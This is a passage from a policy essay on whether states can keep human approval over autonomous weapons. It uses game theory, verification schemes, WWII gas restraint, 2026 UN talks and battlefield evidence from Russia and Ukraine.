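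Strikes on launchers are hard to classify as attack or defence. Hammes objected that an aircraft is the same target in the air and at its home airfield, and shooting the launcher before it fires is often the cheapest way to stop its missiles. If a government counts every strike on a launcher as defence and automates it, humans have very little left to approve. The government could extend the same reasoning to the headquarters that orders the firing and the factory that builds the missiles. A state can prevent this by automating force only against weapons already on their way. Some launchers will then escape while an officer decides whether to strike, and interceptors will have to stop what they fire.

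The software doesn't by itself limit a weapon to defence. An interceptor drone recognises a shape in its camera, steers towards it and explodes, and it would attack trucks if its target library contained trucks instead of drones. The Pentagon has put a single portfolio manager in charge of both offensive and defensive unmanned systems, according to Vincent. A state can still keep the two uses separate, since the directive requires a new senior review before a commander uses an exempted weapon to attack. But a neighbouring state sees only the drones and can't rely on that rule.

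Diplomats argued before the Second World War about whether defensive weapons could be told apart from offensive ones. Jervis recounts that the Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought the answer depended on which end of the weapon one faced. The British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, replied that a blurred border still has clear territory on either side. Jervis mostly agrees with Simon and offers mobility as a test. A weapon that can't move can't be used to invade, so an automatic gun fixed to the roof of a power station is about as purely defensive as weapons get. The same gun on a truck is more ambiguous, because it can advance with an army.

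Even a weapon that only intercepts can help its owner attack. Jervis points out that Egypt couldn't have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences that covered the battlefield. In 1936 the German foreign minister expected the countries of Central Europe to change their foreign policies once German forts kept the French out. Automated defences could have the same effect today. A government that no longer fears retaliation is freer to start a war, and its neighbours will want weapons that can get through its defences. So a state that automates only its defences may still alarm its rivals, even if a human approves every attack it makes.

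Jervis also warns that the side with the shield may hold off every assault and still be unable to end the war without moving into enemy territory to damage the enemy's forces. The defender can also run out of interceptors. With the numbers used for the ship, the defender would need to fire 2,000 interceptors at a thousand missiles, and 90 would still get through. An enemy who can build missiles faster than the defender builds interceptors can exhaust the supply by continuing to attack.

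Under this compromise, a state can still bomb the factories, depots and bridges that the enemy's missiles depend on, and those targets give officers the most time to decide. Waiting for human approval makes it harder to hit mobile launchers, and targets that a weapon has to find after the enemy has jammed its link. The state therefore needs extra interceptors, and the number it needs grows in proportion to the enemy's attacks. That may be a modest burden against an enemy with a few hundred missiles, but the state might not be able to build enough interceptors against one that can launch thousands of missiles a month.

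## The reply that adversaries can agree to keep humans deciding

A state that can't build enough interceptors might instead try to get its enemy to accept the same delay. In the faster duel, A's ten-second wait cuts its chance of winning to 18%, but if B also waits ten seconds, each side again wins half the time.

Adversaries have made similar agreements before. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, trace arms control to the economist Thomas Schelling's 1961 point that war isn't a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. Two states that each want to win can still both prefer to fight without a particular weapon. But one side might do even better by breaking an agreement to require human approval, and the other might not notice.

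### The choice as a game

Suppose states A and B each choose between restraint, which means that a person approves every attack, and automation. The scores below are only illustrative, and higher is better. If both choose restraint, each gets 3. If both automate, each gets 1, because neither has gained on the other and both own weapons that could start or widen a fight by mistake. If only one automates, it gets T and the other gets 0.

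| A's score, B's score | B restrains | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, T |
| A automates | T, 0 | 1, 1 |

If T is 4, this is the prisoner's dilemma. When B restrains, A gets 4 by automating and 3 by restraining. When B automates, A gets 1 by automating and 0 by restraining. A therefore automates whatever it expects B to do, B reasons the same way, and each gets 1 when both could have had 3. Promising to restrain doesn't help, since each side gains by breaking the promise.

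If T is 2, it is an assurance game. A lone automator now does worse than it would under mutual restraint, so A wants to do whatever B does. If A thinks B will restrain with probability p, restraint is worth 3p to A on average, and automation is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is at least as good when

3p ≥ 1 + p, so p ≥ 1/2

A government that thinks its rival is 40% likely to show restraint will automate, even though it would prefer that neither side did, and this is the race that Scharre fears.

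T depends largely on the military questions behind the other two replies. When only A waits ten seconds in the faster duel, B wins 82% of the time, and T is probably high. In the slower duel B wins 51% of the time, a small gain for using weapons that may hit the wrong target, so T could easily be below 3. Good interceptors lower T because they reduce what an attacker gains by being quick. Jamming raises T because a state whose weapons choose their own targets can keep attacking after it loses its communication links. The same two states could therefore be in an assurance game over long-range strikes and a prisoner's dilemma over drones at the front.

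A unilateral rule has opposite effects in the two games. Suppose A commits itself to human approval whatever B does, and B believes it. In the assurance game, B is then nearly certain that A will show restraint, so its best response is to do the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, B's best response is to automate, because A's commitment guarantees it a score of 4 for doing so. Supporters of human approval are therefore recommending incompatible policies if some want a state to keep the rule unconditionally and others want to use it as a bargaining chip.

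Most states also have more than one possible enemy. If a state faces three rivals, each independently 80% likely to refrain from automating, the chance that all three refrain is only 51%. If one rival automating is enough to reduce the state's score to 0, that chance is barely above the threshold.

### When the game repeats

The prisoner's dilemma is less bleak if the same two states play it again and again. A round could be a year of peacetime or a week of war. Suppose each side restrains until it sees the other automate, and then automates for good. Let δ be the weight a government puts on the next round compared with the current one. Restraining for ever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). Cheating earns 4 once and 1 in every later round, or 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when

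3 ≥ 4(1 − δ) + δ, so δ ≥ 1/3

Most governments would meet this condition in peacetime, since they only need to care a third as much about next year as about this one. But it assumes the victim notices cheating after one round. If cheating stays hidden for k rounds, the cheater collects 4 in each of them, and the condition becomes δ^k ≥ 1/3. δ must then be at least 0.58 for two rounds and about 0.80 for five.

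A decisive war lowers δ because the weight a state puts on the next round includes the chance that the round will happen. Two states that expect to skirmish over a border for 20 years have a δ close to 1. In a war that might end this month with one government's collapse, a cheater may never face retaliation. Suppose a government discounts the next round by 10% and thinks there is a 60% chance that the war will be over by then. Its δ is 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36, just enough for restraint if the enemy would spot cheating at once. If detection takes two rounds, the weight on retaliation falls to δ², or 0.13, and restraint fails. Automating in secret could also make a quick victory more likely, further reducing the chance of punishment.

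Under permanent retaliation, one false accusation would end the bargain for good. Retaliating for a single round and then returning to restraint is more forgiving, but it deters less, so the bargain holds only if δ is at least 1/2. A state also can't threaten to automate unless it has the software ready, and a rival who learns of that software may take it for preparation to cheat.

### Whether anyone could see the rule broken

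Older arms control treaties mostly limited things that inspectors could count or measure. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only one of them, and inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Human approval has no physical signature that inspectors could measure in this way. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, points out that autonomy may be "just a setting" on a drone that a person otherwise flies by remote control.

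Inspecting a weapon's software wouldn't settle whether a state is keeping such an agreement. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, expects armed forces to reject such an inspection as far too intrusive, and a state could load different software once the inspectors had left. He quotes a US government commission on AI that called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable".

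Kallenborn would look for evidence on the battlefield instead. A drone that reacts faster than any person could may be acting without human control, and so may a swarm of hundreds that keeps adapting to events. Wrecks can also provide evidence, since a drone with no means of receiving commands almost certainly chose its own target, and one with no chip suited to AI probably couldn't have. Most doubtful cases will involve drones with both a radio and a capable chip, because either the drone or a person could have chosen the target. Some military drones also destroy themselves or encrypt their data, which makes their wrecks harder to examine. Speed is weaker evidence than it seems, because an operator may have approved the target well before the weapon reached it.

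These problems have already arisen with one accusation. A UN report in March 2021 alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone that way, but acknowledged that Turkish drones could do it. Three years later, Altmann said only that early autonomous weapons "may have been used" there.

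### Sealed records of human control

The most detailed answer comes from two physicists, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, who gave up on proving in advance that a weapon can't act alone. They proposed a way to prove afterwards that a person had ordered each attack. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, rely on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code. Changing one bit of the file changes the code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. With the details that Altmann added in 2024, the scheme works like this:

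1. When an operator orders an attack, the control station records what the operator saw, a video of their hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The weapon separately records its own shot or launch.
2. A "glass box", whose hardware and software are open for all parties to examine, stores a hash of the record with the time.
3. The station sends the code to another glass box on the weapon. A match between the two boxes is evidence that the weapon was in contact with that station, and the time stamps show whether the command came before the shot.
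4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the codes from time to time. The state keeps the records, so the inspectors learn nothing about its tactics.
5. Months later, the organisation picks an attack, at random or because someone has raised doubts, and asks for the record. If its hash matches the stored code, nobody has altered the record since the attack.

Altmann thinks the extra cost would be negligible, because armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks. The treaty would also allow supervised systems to fire by themselves at incoming missiles and shells, but only to protect inhabited places or crewed vehicles when a person couldn't react in time.

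A matching hash shows that a record is unchanged, but not that it was accurate to begin with. A state could let software choose the targets and have a soldier press the button each time. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is hard to prove that a particular person gave a command. It is harder still to prove that the person deliberated. The Israeli officer who recalled spending 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets could have produced flawless records. The 2013 proposal tries to prevent this by requiring commanders to be able to judge a target without relying on the machine's assessment, and to hold fire if they can't. Inspectors could check how long the raw video was on the screen, but they would have to guess whether anyone had thought about it. Taken literally, the requirement would also forbid a commander to approve a target because software had recognised it, which armies that have bought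 such software are unlikely to accept.

The scheme covers only registered weapons with working boxes. If a state launches an unregistered drone, the organisation has no code to check and can ask for the missing record only if somebody noticed the attack and identified who launched it.

Jamming is also a problem for the scheme, which treats contact between station and weapon at the moment of attack as evidence of control. If a drone loses its link and relies on last-mile autonomy to reach an approved target, its operator has followed the rule but can't provide that evidence. For drones that blow themselves up, Altmann proposes that the weapon send its data to the station just before impact, but jamming could block that too. He says the rules for such weapons still need work, and that researchers have yet to study systematically how a state might cheat.

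Cheating would also come to light late, because states would release records only once the enemy could no longer use them. Altmann expects this to take months but probably not much more than a year. If a round lasts a month and cheating is discovered after 12 months, δ has to be at least 0.91. A state could comply for a decade and then change the setting on the first day of a war. Gubrud and Altmann partly answer this by arguing that powerful autonomous weapons need extensive testing and would be hard to develop in secret. Their argument is more convincing for a swarm that hunts warships than for a small drone that needs only a software update.

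The records would therefore help most in an assurance game, where both states want to show that they are complying and the proof raises each one's estimate of p. In a prisoner's dilemma, the records would reveal some cheating, but probably too late to matter in a short war.

### Why armies held back from gas

States often agree to limit weapons without requiring inspections. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University, examined 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that 40% of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. The centre presents this as a warning to optimists about governing AI. Gubrud and Altmann are somewhat encouraged that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers even though neither ban has compliance measures, but those weapons were never likely to decide a war.

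Gas in the Second World War is a harder test. Both sides had used it heavily in the First. Germany, Britain and the United States all held large stocks, and Germany had also developed nerve agents, which were far deadlier than anything the Allies had. Yet Germany fought Britain and the United States for years without either side using gas on the battlefield.

Revulsion and law can't be the whole explanation. The Nazi government murdered huge numbers of people with gas in its camps, and Japan used gas repeatedly against Chinese troops. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned using gas but not owning it, several parties had reserved the right to retaliate, and the United States hadn't ratified it. The victims in the camps and in China couldn't retaliate with gas, whereas Britain and Germany could each have gassed the other's cities.

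In 1942 Churchill announced that if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, Britain would use it against Germany. In 1943 Roosevelt promised that the United States would not use gas first but would retaliate if anyone else did. German experts also suspected, wrongly, that the Allies had nerve agents. That error helped prevent gas warfare, because the bargain was about using gas, and a state that overestimated its enemy's stocks had more reason not to start. A similar error about automation would do harm, because a government that wrongly believes its enemy has stopped requiring human approval has a reason to stop too.

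Several other things made restraint easier:

- Troops under a gas attack would generally have known it within minutes or hours, so k was close to its minimum.
- "No gas" was a line that every soldier understood, with no need to define how much gas was too much.
- Gas promised only a modest advantage against an enemy with masks, and it could slow the attacker's own advance.
- The war went on for years, so anyone tempted to use gas in one month had to expect the reply in the next.

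Restraint was still fragile. In December 1943 German bombers hit an American ship in the Italian port of Bari. It was secretly carrying mustard gas bombs in case Germany used gas first. The gas killed dozens of people, but a doctor traced it to the Allies' own cargo, and no gas war followed. In July 1944 Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider using gas on Germany, and they advised against it, partly because Germany would retaliate. The game would also predict that a government facing certain defeat has nothing to lose by cheating, but Germany didn't use its nerve agents even in 1945. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because by then Germany had lost control of the air and would have struggled to deliver them.

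A rule requiring human approval meets fewer of these conditions. A soldier attacked by a drone can't tell whether a person approved the strike, and "approval" is a much vaguer line than "no gas". Automation may also be more useful than gas was, at least in the fastest engagements. Retaliation would be quicker to organise than it was with gas, because a state that had the software ready could change its settings in hours. If a long war between equals gave both sides time to detect cheating and answer it, restraint might last. But the Second World War was also long, and the rules on submarine warfare collapsed early in it.

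### What governments have agreed so far

The main negotiations take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014.

States made some progress in the autumn of 2026. On 5 September, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The government experts who negotiated it left open whether the eventual rules would be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). In October, 163 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots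 welcomed the result in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) described the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference met from 16 to 21 November. Khaama Press reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, and that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) also lists the United States among the states that resisted a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban, and *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (CNA, 2026) attributes the watered-down result to American and Russian opposition.

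Early on Saturday the delegates agreed on a two-year mandate for a group of government experts to draft an instrument and recommend its legal force. The group could still recommend a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", Anews reported, although the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity.

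For a state deciding whether it can safely adopt a deliberation requirement, who the supporters are matters more than how many there are. The 163 votes in October would be reassuring if the state's likely enemies were among them and meant to act on their vote. A binding treaty without Russia would do little for a country that fears a Russian attack. But a government that opposes a binding mandate doesn't necessarily intend to automate. It might prefer mutual restraint but refuse to be bound because it expects others to cheat undetected, leaving it with a score of 0. Altmann remarks that governments have sometimes used doubts about verification as a pretext when they simply didn't want a treaty, and an outsider can't easily tell such a pretext from a real doubt.

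Even a binding treaty might not require a person to approve each attack. The ICRC wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots takes a similar position. Such rules might still allow a state to field a drone that hunts tanks by itself, within limits on where and for how long. An opponent that insisted on approving every strike would then face a faster enemy that was obeying the treaty. Gubrud and Altmann's proposal, under which a person must select each target, comes much closer to requiring deliberation on both sides, and would require the military powers to give up much more.

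The United States has preferred voluntary commitments. In February 2023 it launched a non-binding Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. The number of states endorsing it passed 50 in 2024, but China and Russia were not among them. The declaration calls on states to test military AI, train the people who use it and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, and a fully autonomous weapon could meet all of these conditions.

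In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is about the easiest case for mutual restraint, because a government that let software launch its missiles would save minutes at most and risk annihilation over a false alarm. T is therefore well below 3 here. The statement included no means of verification, and it doesn't apply to conventional weapons.

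Presidents Trump and Xi added a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents in September 2026, but their summit produced no formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026). The passages that ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes from the two governments' descriptions of the dialogue do not mention weapons. The closest either government has come is a November remark by the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who expected the two sides to compare methods for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". The Russian state outlet Sputnik quotes him in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

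The two governments may have little to share through the channel at first. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, and that several Chinese agencies share the job of oversight. They expect binding, verifiable agreements to take both countries a long time. Their worry about company reporting applies less to weapons, since an army can find out what its own drones did without asking a company, though it would still have to be willing to tell its adversary.

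### Smaller bargains

Rivals might agree on how autonomous weapons should behave near each other long before they agree to give them up. The obvious model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other and had sometimes collided. Without giving up any ships, the two governments agreed to keep them clear of each other's formations, stop aiming guns and missiles in mock attacks, and signal their intentions. Officers from both navies then met every year to review complaints.

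A similar agreement for uncrewed boats and aircraft could set minimum distances, forbid them to fire warning shots, and require a pause for human confirmation before they return fire in peacetime. The other side can see most violations without inspecting the software. For example, a boat that comes within 200 metres has broken a 500-metre rule whether a person or a program was steering.

Gubrud doubts that Scharre's suggested "rules of the road" would be easier to agree on than a ban. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?*, he argues that states unable to agree on a simple ban are even less likely to agree on a complicated set of rules. The 1972 agreement is evidence against him. Its rules were fairly detailed, and the two navies accepted them because they had to give up so little, whereas even a one-sentence ban can require a state to give up a weapon it thinks it needs.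 His other objection is stronger. If machines on both sides misread a situation, they may start fighting before anyone has recognized the false alarm. An incident channel is no use in the first few seconds, so the pause has to be built into the weapons, and each side has only the other's good faith as a guarantee that it is there.

Incident rules can also weaken the case for restraint, because they make mutual automation less dangerous and so raise its score. If that score rises from 1 to 1.5, restraint in the assurance game is the better choice only if the rival is at least 60% likely to restrain, up from 50%, and δ in the repeated dilemma must be at least 0.4 instead of 1/3. Both shifts are small, and a government that expects automation anyway should still want the rules, though one that hopes to prevent automation has more reason to hesitate.

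Fujimoto and Benz suspect it may be too early for formal limits on military AI, and look to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness rather than by cutting weapons. Altmann's sealed records could begin as such a measure. A state accused of letting a drone choose whom to attack could hand over the record of that strike, and a trusted intermediary holding the record's hash could confirm that nobody had altered it. This would not require a treaty, although the state would presumably volunteer only the records that cleared it.

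Adversaries could instead limit something that inspectors can see. Gubrud and Altmann say that a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be straightforward to verify, because most of them obviously have no room for a crew. Altmann considers a worldwide ban hopeless now that around 40 countries own armed drones. Two rivals might still manage a ban in one strait or along one border, where each could watch for uncrewed craft without needing to know who or what controlled them. They would also have to give up remote-controlled drones there, even those for which a person approves every strike.

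## Whether adversaries are in fact automating faster

A government considering restraint in exchange for a rival's restraint has to estimate what the rival is already doing. The argument against human approval assumes that at least one likely enemy has taken people out of its attacks or soon will. Public evidence comes from officials' descriptions of an enemy, the enemy's own military writing, the weapons it fields, and how its troops use them. Only the last bears directly on the question, and outsiders see very little of it. An army can own drones that can choose their own targets and still have a person pick every target, as reportedly happens with the Altius.

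### What officers say about the other side

Ross Coffman, a retired lieutenant general and former deputy commander of US Army Futures Command, told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace humans with AI. He gave the example of a weapon that detects movement and fires automatically, and said "that's what our adversaries are developing." A photo caption in the article makes the stronger claim that China and Russia have "no qualms" about replacing people.

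Coffman cites no document, test or battlefield case in the article. He may have seen classified intelligence that supports him, but readers can't check it. His example, a gun that fires at anything that moves, also has little to do with speed. It works roughly like a landmine and wouldn't help an army hit a ship or a missile launcher sooner.

Ukrainian officers make similar claims about Russia. Major General Vladyslav Klochkov described a new version of the Shahed attack drone as a "digital predator" that picks the most valuable target by itself, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. Ukrainians can take apart the Russian drones they recover, so they know more about Russian hardware than Coffman's audience knows about Chinese hardware. But Ukraine wants its allies to stop American chips from reaching Russia, which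 gives its officials a reason to make a drone with an American chip sound alarming.

### What China's military writes

China's leaders certainly want more autonomous weapons. In his report to the Communist Party congress in 2022, Xi Jinping promised to "speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities", as FDD's *WarWolves* (2026) records. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) calls the wider programme "intelligentization". It comes after mechanization, which gave the army engines and armour, and informatization, which gave it networks and data. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a PLA doctrinal text, describes intelligentization as a "new military revolution", according to ISW's *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). (ISW, the Institute for the Study of War, is a Washington think tank.)

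Some Chinese authors expect machines to make many of the decisions. The Washington Times (2026) quotes a text by the military author Chai Shan, who calls intelligentized air combat inevitable and imagines groups of uncrewed aircraft controlled by AI decision-making systems. A US Air Force think tank said the text had "the imprimatur of orthodoxy". Chai also expects crewed aircraft to keep flying, supported by drones, but doesn't make clear whether the crews would approve the drones' targets.

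The term "battlefield singularity" belongs to this literature. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the PLA, popularized it in the West with a 2017 study. An officer who expects combat to outpace human decisions may want to reach that point first or may dread it, so the term is little evidence of what the PLA has ordered its units to do.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied PLA contracts from 2020. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* reports that some PLA officers had expressed serious reservations about developing lethal autonomous weapons, while PLA-affiliated laboratories were working on target recognition and fire control that could go into such weapons. These findings are compatible, since an army can research a weapon it has doubts about, if only because it fears that someone else will build it.

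In public, Chinese defence leaders have committed themselves to keeping human control over weapons, according to BusinessWorld. How much this means depends on what China counts as losing control. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, China gave lethal autonomous weapons five characteristics:

- They carry enough of a payload to kill.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
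- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill and maim regardless of conditions or targets.
- They learn from their surroundings and can develop beyond what people expected.

In 2022 China used essentially the same list to define "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, and classed weapons that people can suspend at any time as acceptable. On the natural reading, a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China would give up little by renouncing it. A drone that finds and attacks tanks by itself would be acceptable if an operator could call it back. China could therefore field weapons that attack without waiting for approval and still keep its promise of human control. The American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" could also permit such weapons.

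The Chinese doctrine that most threatens a state that requires human deliberation may be one that doesn't depend on autonomous weapons. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) describe this doctrine, "system destruction warfare", in *China's Military AI Wish List*. The Pentagon thinks it is probably the main theory behind China's way of war. The PLA would try to paralyse an enemy by striking its communication networks, sensors and command posts. If that worked, human approvals would stop reaching the enemy's weapons.

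### What China buys and shows

Probasco and her colleagues examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Most of the requests about targeting concerned finding, fixing and tracking targets, which come before the decision to attack, and a few concerned assessing damage after a strike. Like the American military, the PLA is experimenting with AI to speed up its version of Boyd's loop.

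Other requests seem more ambitious. One was for a system to control more than 80 airborne craft at once over more than 200 miles. Another was for software built on DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, to command a cluster of unmanned vehicles, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. One officer could hardly approve each target for 80 aircraft in a fast battle, but he could approve targets in groups, or the aircraft might only be doing reconnaissance.

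These documents have serious limits as evidence. A request shows only what a buyer wants, and most of these had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. The authors found no requests for major weapons systems. They had no classified documents, and they left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to later studies. A weapon that attacks without approval would most likely appear in one of those two sets of documents, so its absence here offers little reassurance.

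Contracts are somewhat better evidence than requests because the army has chosen a supplier. Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Army to Rival the US* summarises a CSET study of 2,857 AI-related contracts awarded to 1,560 organisations in the same two years, so Chinese military AI is evidently a broad effort. A count of suppliers can't show whether their products work in combat or who will choose the targets.

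Demonstrations are more dramatic. In a 2026 video on Chinese state television, engineers from the state-owned firm CETC presented a swarm of 96 drones with one person in charge and claimed that the drones could finish a mission together "even with zero signal" and work "without human controls", according to Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026). CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways* summarises an article in The Diplomat about PLA-linked research on lethal swarms for city fighting with minimal human oversight, particularly in a war over Taiwan.

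A video like CETC's should change an analyst's mind only a little. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that China will let its weapons attack without approval. If China has such a plan, it would very probably show off the swarm, say with a probability of 90%. If it means to keep people deciding, it might show the swarm anyway to intimidate Taiwan or win orders for CETC, say with a probability of 70%. Her estimate should then rise to

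0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.76

or about 36%. The probabilities are invented, but the small change is typical of evidence that a state would produce whichever plan it had.

Evidence of actual use would be far more informative, but there is almost none for China because it hasn't fought a major war since 1979.

### Russia's V2U

Russia may already have a weapon that attacks without human approval, the V2U. Russian troops launch this small winged drone from a catapult, and it destroys itself when it hits its target. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, the HUR, published details of it on 9 June 2025. Russian forces first used it in Ukraine's Sumy region in February 2025. By mid-May they were launching as many as 30 to 50 a day, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian drone expert quoted in Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous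 loitering munition* (2025).

The HUR claims that the V2U can search for and select targets by itself. The claim fits its hardware, which includes a good camera, an Nvidia Jetson Orin processor that can run image-recognition software, and a drive that can hold pictures of the terrain. ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) relays reports that no operator has to authorise the final strike.

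The most suggestive incident took place in the village of Velykyi Burluk in May 2025. Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us formed a circle, then dived at vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market. The drones' wings were different colours, which he believes helped them recognise one another and hold formation. Pilots steering by hand would have had less need of such markings.

But an operator can also fly the V2U manually, watching its video and steering it over the mobile phone network through a modem with a Ukrainian SIM card. The HUR's technical description, quoted in SMG Conferences' *AI-enabled Russian loitering munition built on NVIDIA, Sony, Intel components*, is more cautious than the headlines and lists "automatic targeting possible". Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* adds that the drone could find and attack Ukrainian forces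 by itself only if its developers had trained the models well.

The attack on the village has several possible explanations. John Hardie, who wrote the Long War Journal article, suggests that the software may have confused civilian vehicles with military ones, or that programmers may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because Ukrainian soldiers often drive them. A Russian operator could also have picked the depot and the market over the phone link. Kallenborn's tests can't show which explanation is right, because the wrecks contain both a radio and a capable chip.

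Given its hardware, the drone can probably do what the HUR claims. Whether Russian crews routinely let it choose targets is much less certain. Even if they did, 50 drones a day would be about 18,000 a year, less than 1% of the nearly two million drones that Ukraine alone built in 2024.

Other Russian drones leave more decisions to people. Russian developers say the Tyuvik, a light attack drone, strikes by itself after an operator chooses the target. The older Lancet-3 also has a mode that locks on to a target, but this mode worked badly at first. In footage published in January 2024, a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. ISW concluded in June 2025 that neither Russia nor Ukraine was yet using AI drones at scale.

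### Ukraine's terminal guidance

The best-documented automation of attack belongs to Ukraine, which is defending itself against an invasion and has American support. The main technology is terminal guidance, another name for last-mile autonomy. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by Kateryna Bondar based on dozens of interviews, describes how a crew uses a common system called the VGI-9:

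1. The pilot enters a PIN code, so that Russians who capture the drone can't use its targeting, and flies the drone towards the front by hand.
2. The pilot's screen shows how badly jamming is affecting the signal. If the link is about to fail, the pilot switches on a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction until the drone has passed through the jammed area.
3. The pilot searches for a target, confirms it by eye and locks on to it.
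4. The software follows the target in the camera image and steers the drone into it. If the link still works, the pilot can make small corrections.

A Ukrainian pilot who calls himself Lipa used a similar drone, the Bumblebee, near the village of Borysivka. Reconnaissance had found signs of a Russian drone crew in some abandoned warehouses, and two other pilots had already lost ordinary drones there to jamming. Lipa's navigator compared the Bumblebee's video with a digital map and confirmed the building. Lipa then locked on and flipped a switch that handed control to the software. The drone lost its connection as it neared the ground, but continued and exploded against the outer wall. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* reports that, according to the manufacturer, Bumblebees had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by the spring of 2025.

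Bondar's interviewees reported that hit rates had improved greatly. The table's last column is the average number of drones needed per hit, which is 1 divided by the hit rate.

| How the drone reaches its target | Reported hit rate | Drones per hit |
|---|---|---|
| Steered by hand, typical | 10–20% | 5 to 10 |
| Steered by hand, highly skilled pilot | 30–50% | 2 to 3.3 |
| Terminal guidance | 70–80% | 1.25 to 1.4 |

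This matches what crews told Bondar, that one or two drones now often do a job that used to take eight or nine. The gain over a highly skilled pilot is smaller, and much of the software's value is that it lets a beginner hit targets after a day's training or less.

These figures come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers. Nobody ran a controlled trial, the manufacturers had a commercial interest in good results, and crews may have saved their best drones for easier targets. A "hit" means a strike within what operators call a reasonable radius, so the drone may reach a tank without destroying it. In May 2025, ISW relayed a gloomier account from a Ukrainian developer, who called the technology "raw" and said that it worked poorly on small drones at the front, lost moving targets, and could not recognise targets from 500 metres away.

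Even if the higher figures are right, they aren't evidence that removing human approval improves the hit rate. In every row of the table, a person has usually chosen the target, and the drone reaches it more often because software has taken over the steering. A state that requires human deliberation could therefore get the full improvement.

Ukraine has been adopting these systems quickly. It began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the drones it built that year. Bondar estimated that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, according to Breaking Defense (2025). If the AI-guided half of a fleet hit 75% of the time and the other half 15%, the average would be 45%, three times the old rate. By January 2026, however, VTC News reports that people still steered most drones all the way, and that those drones caused most of the casualties.

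### How often a person still picks the target

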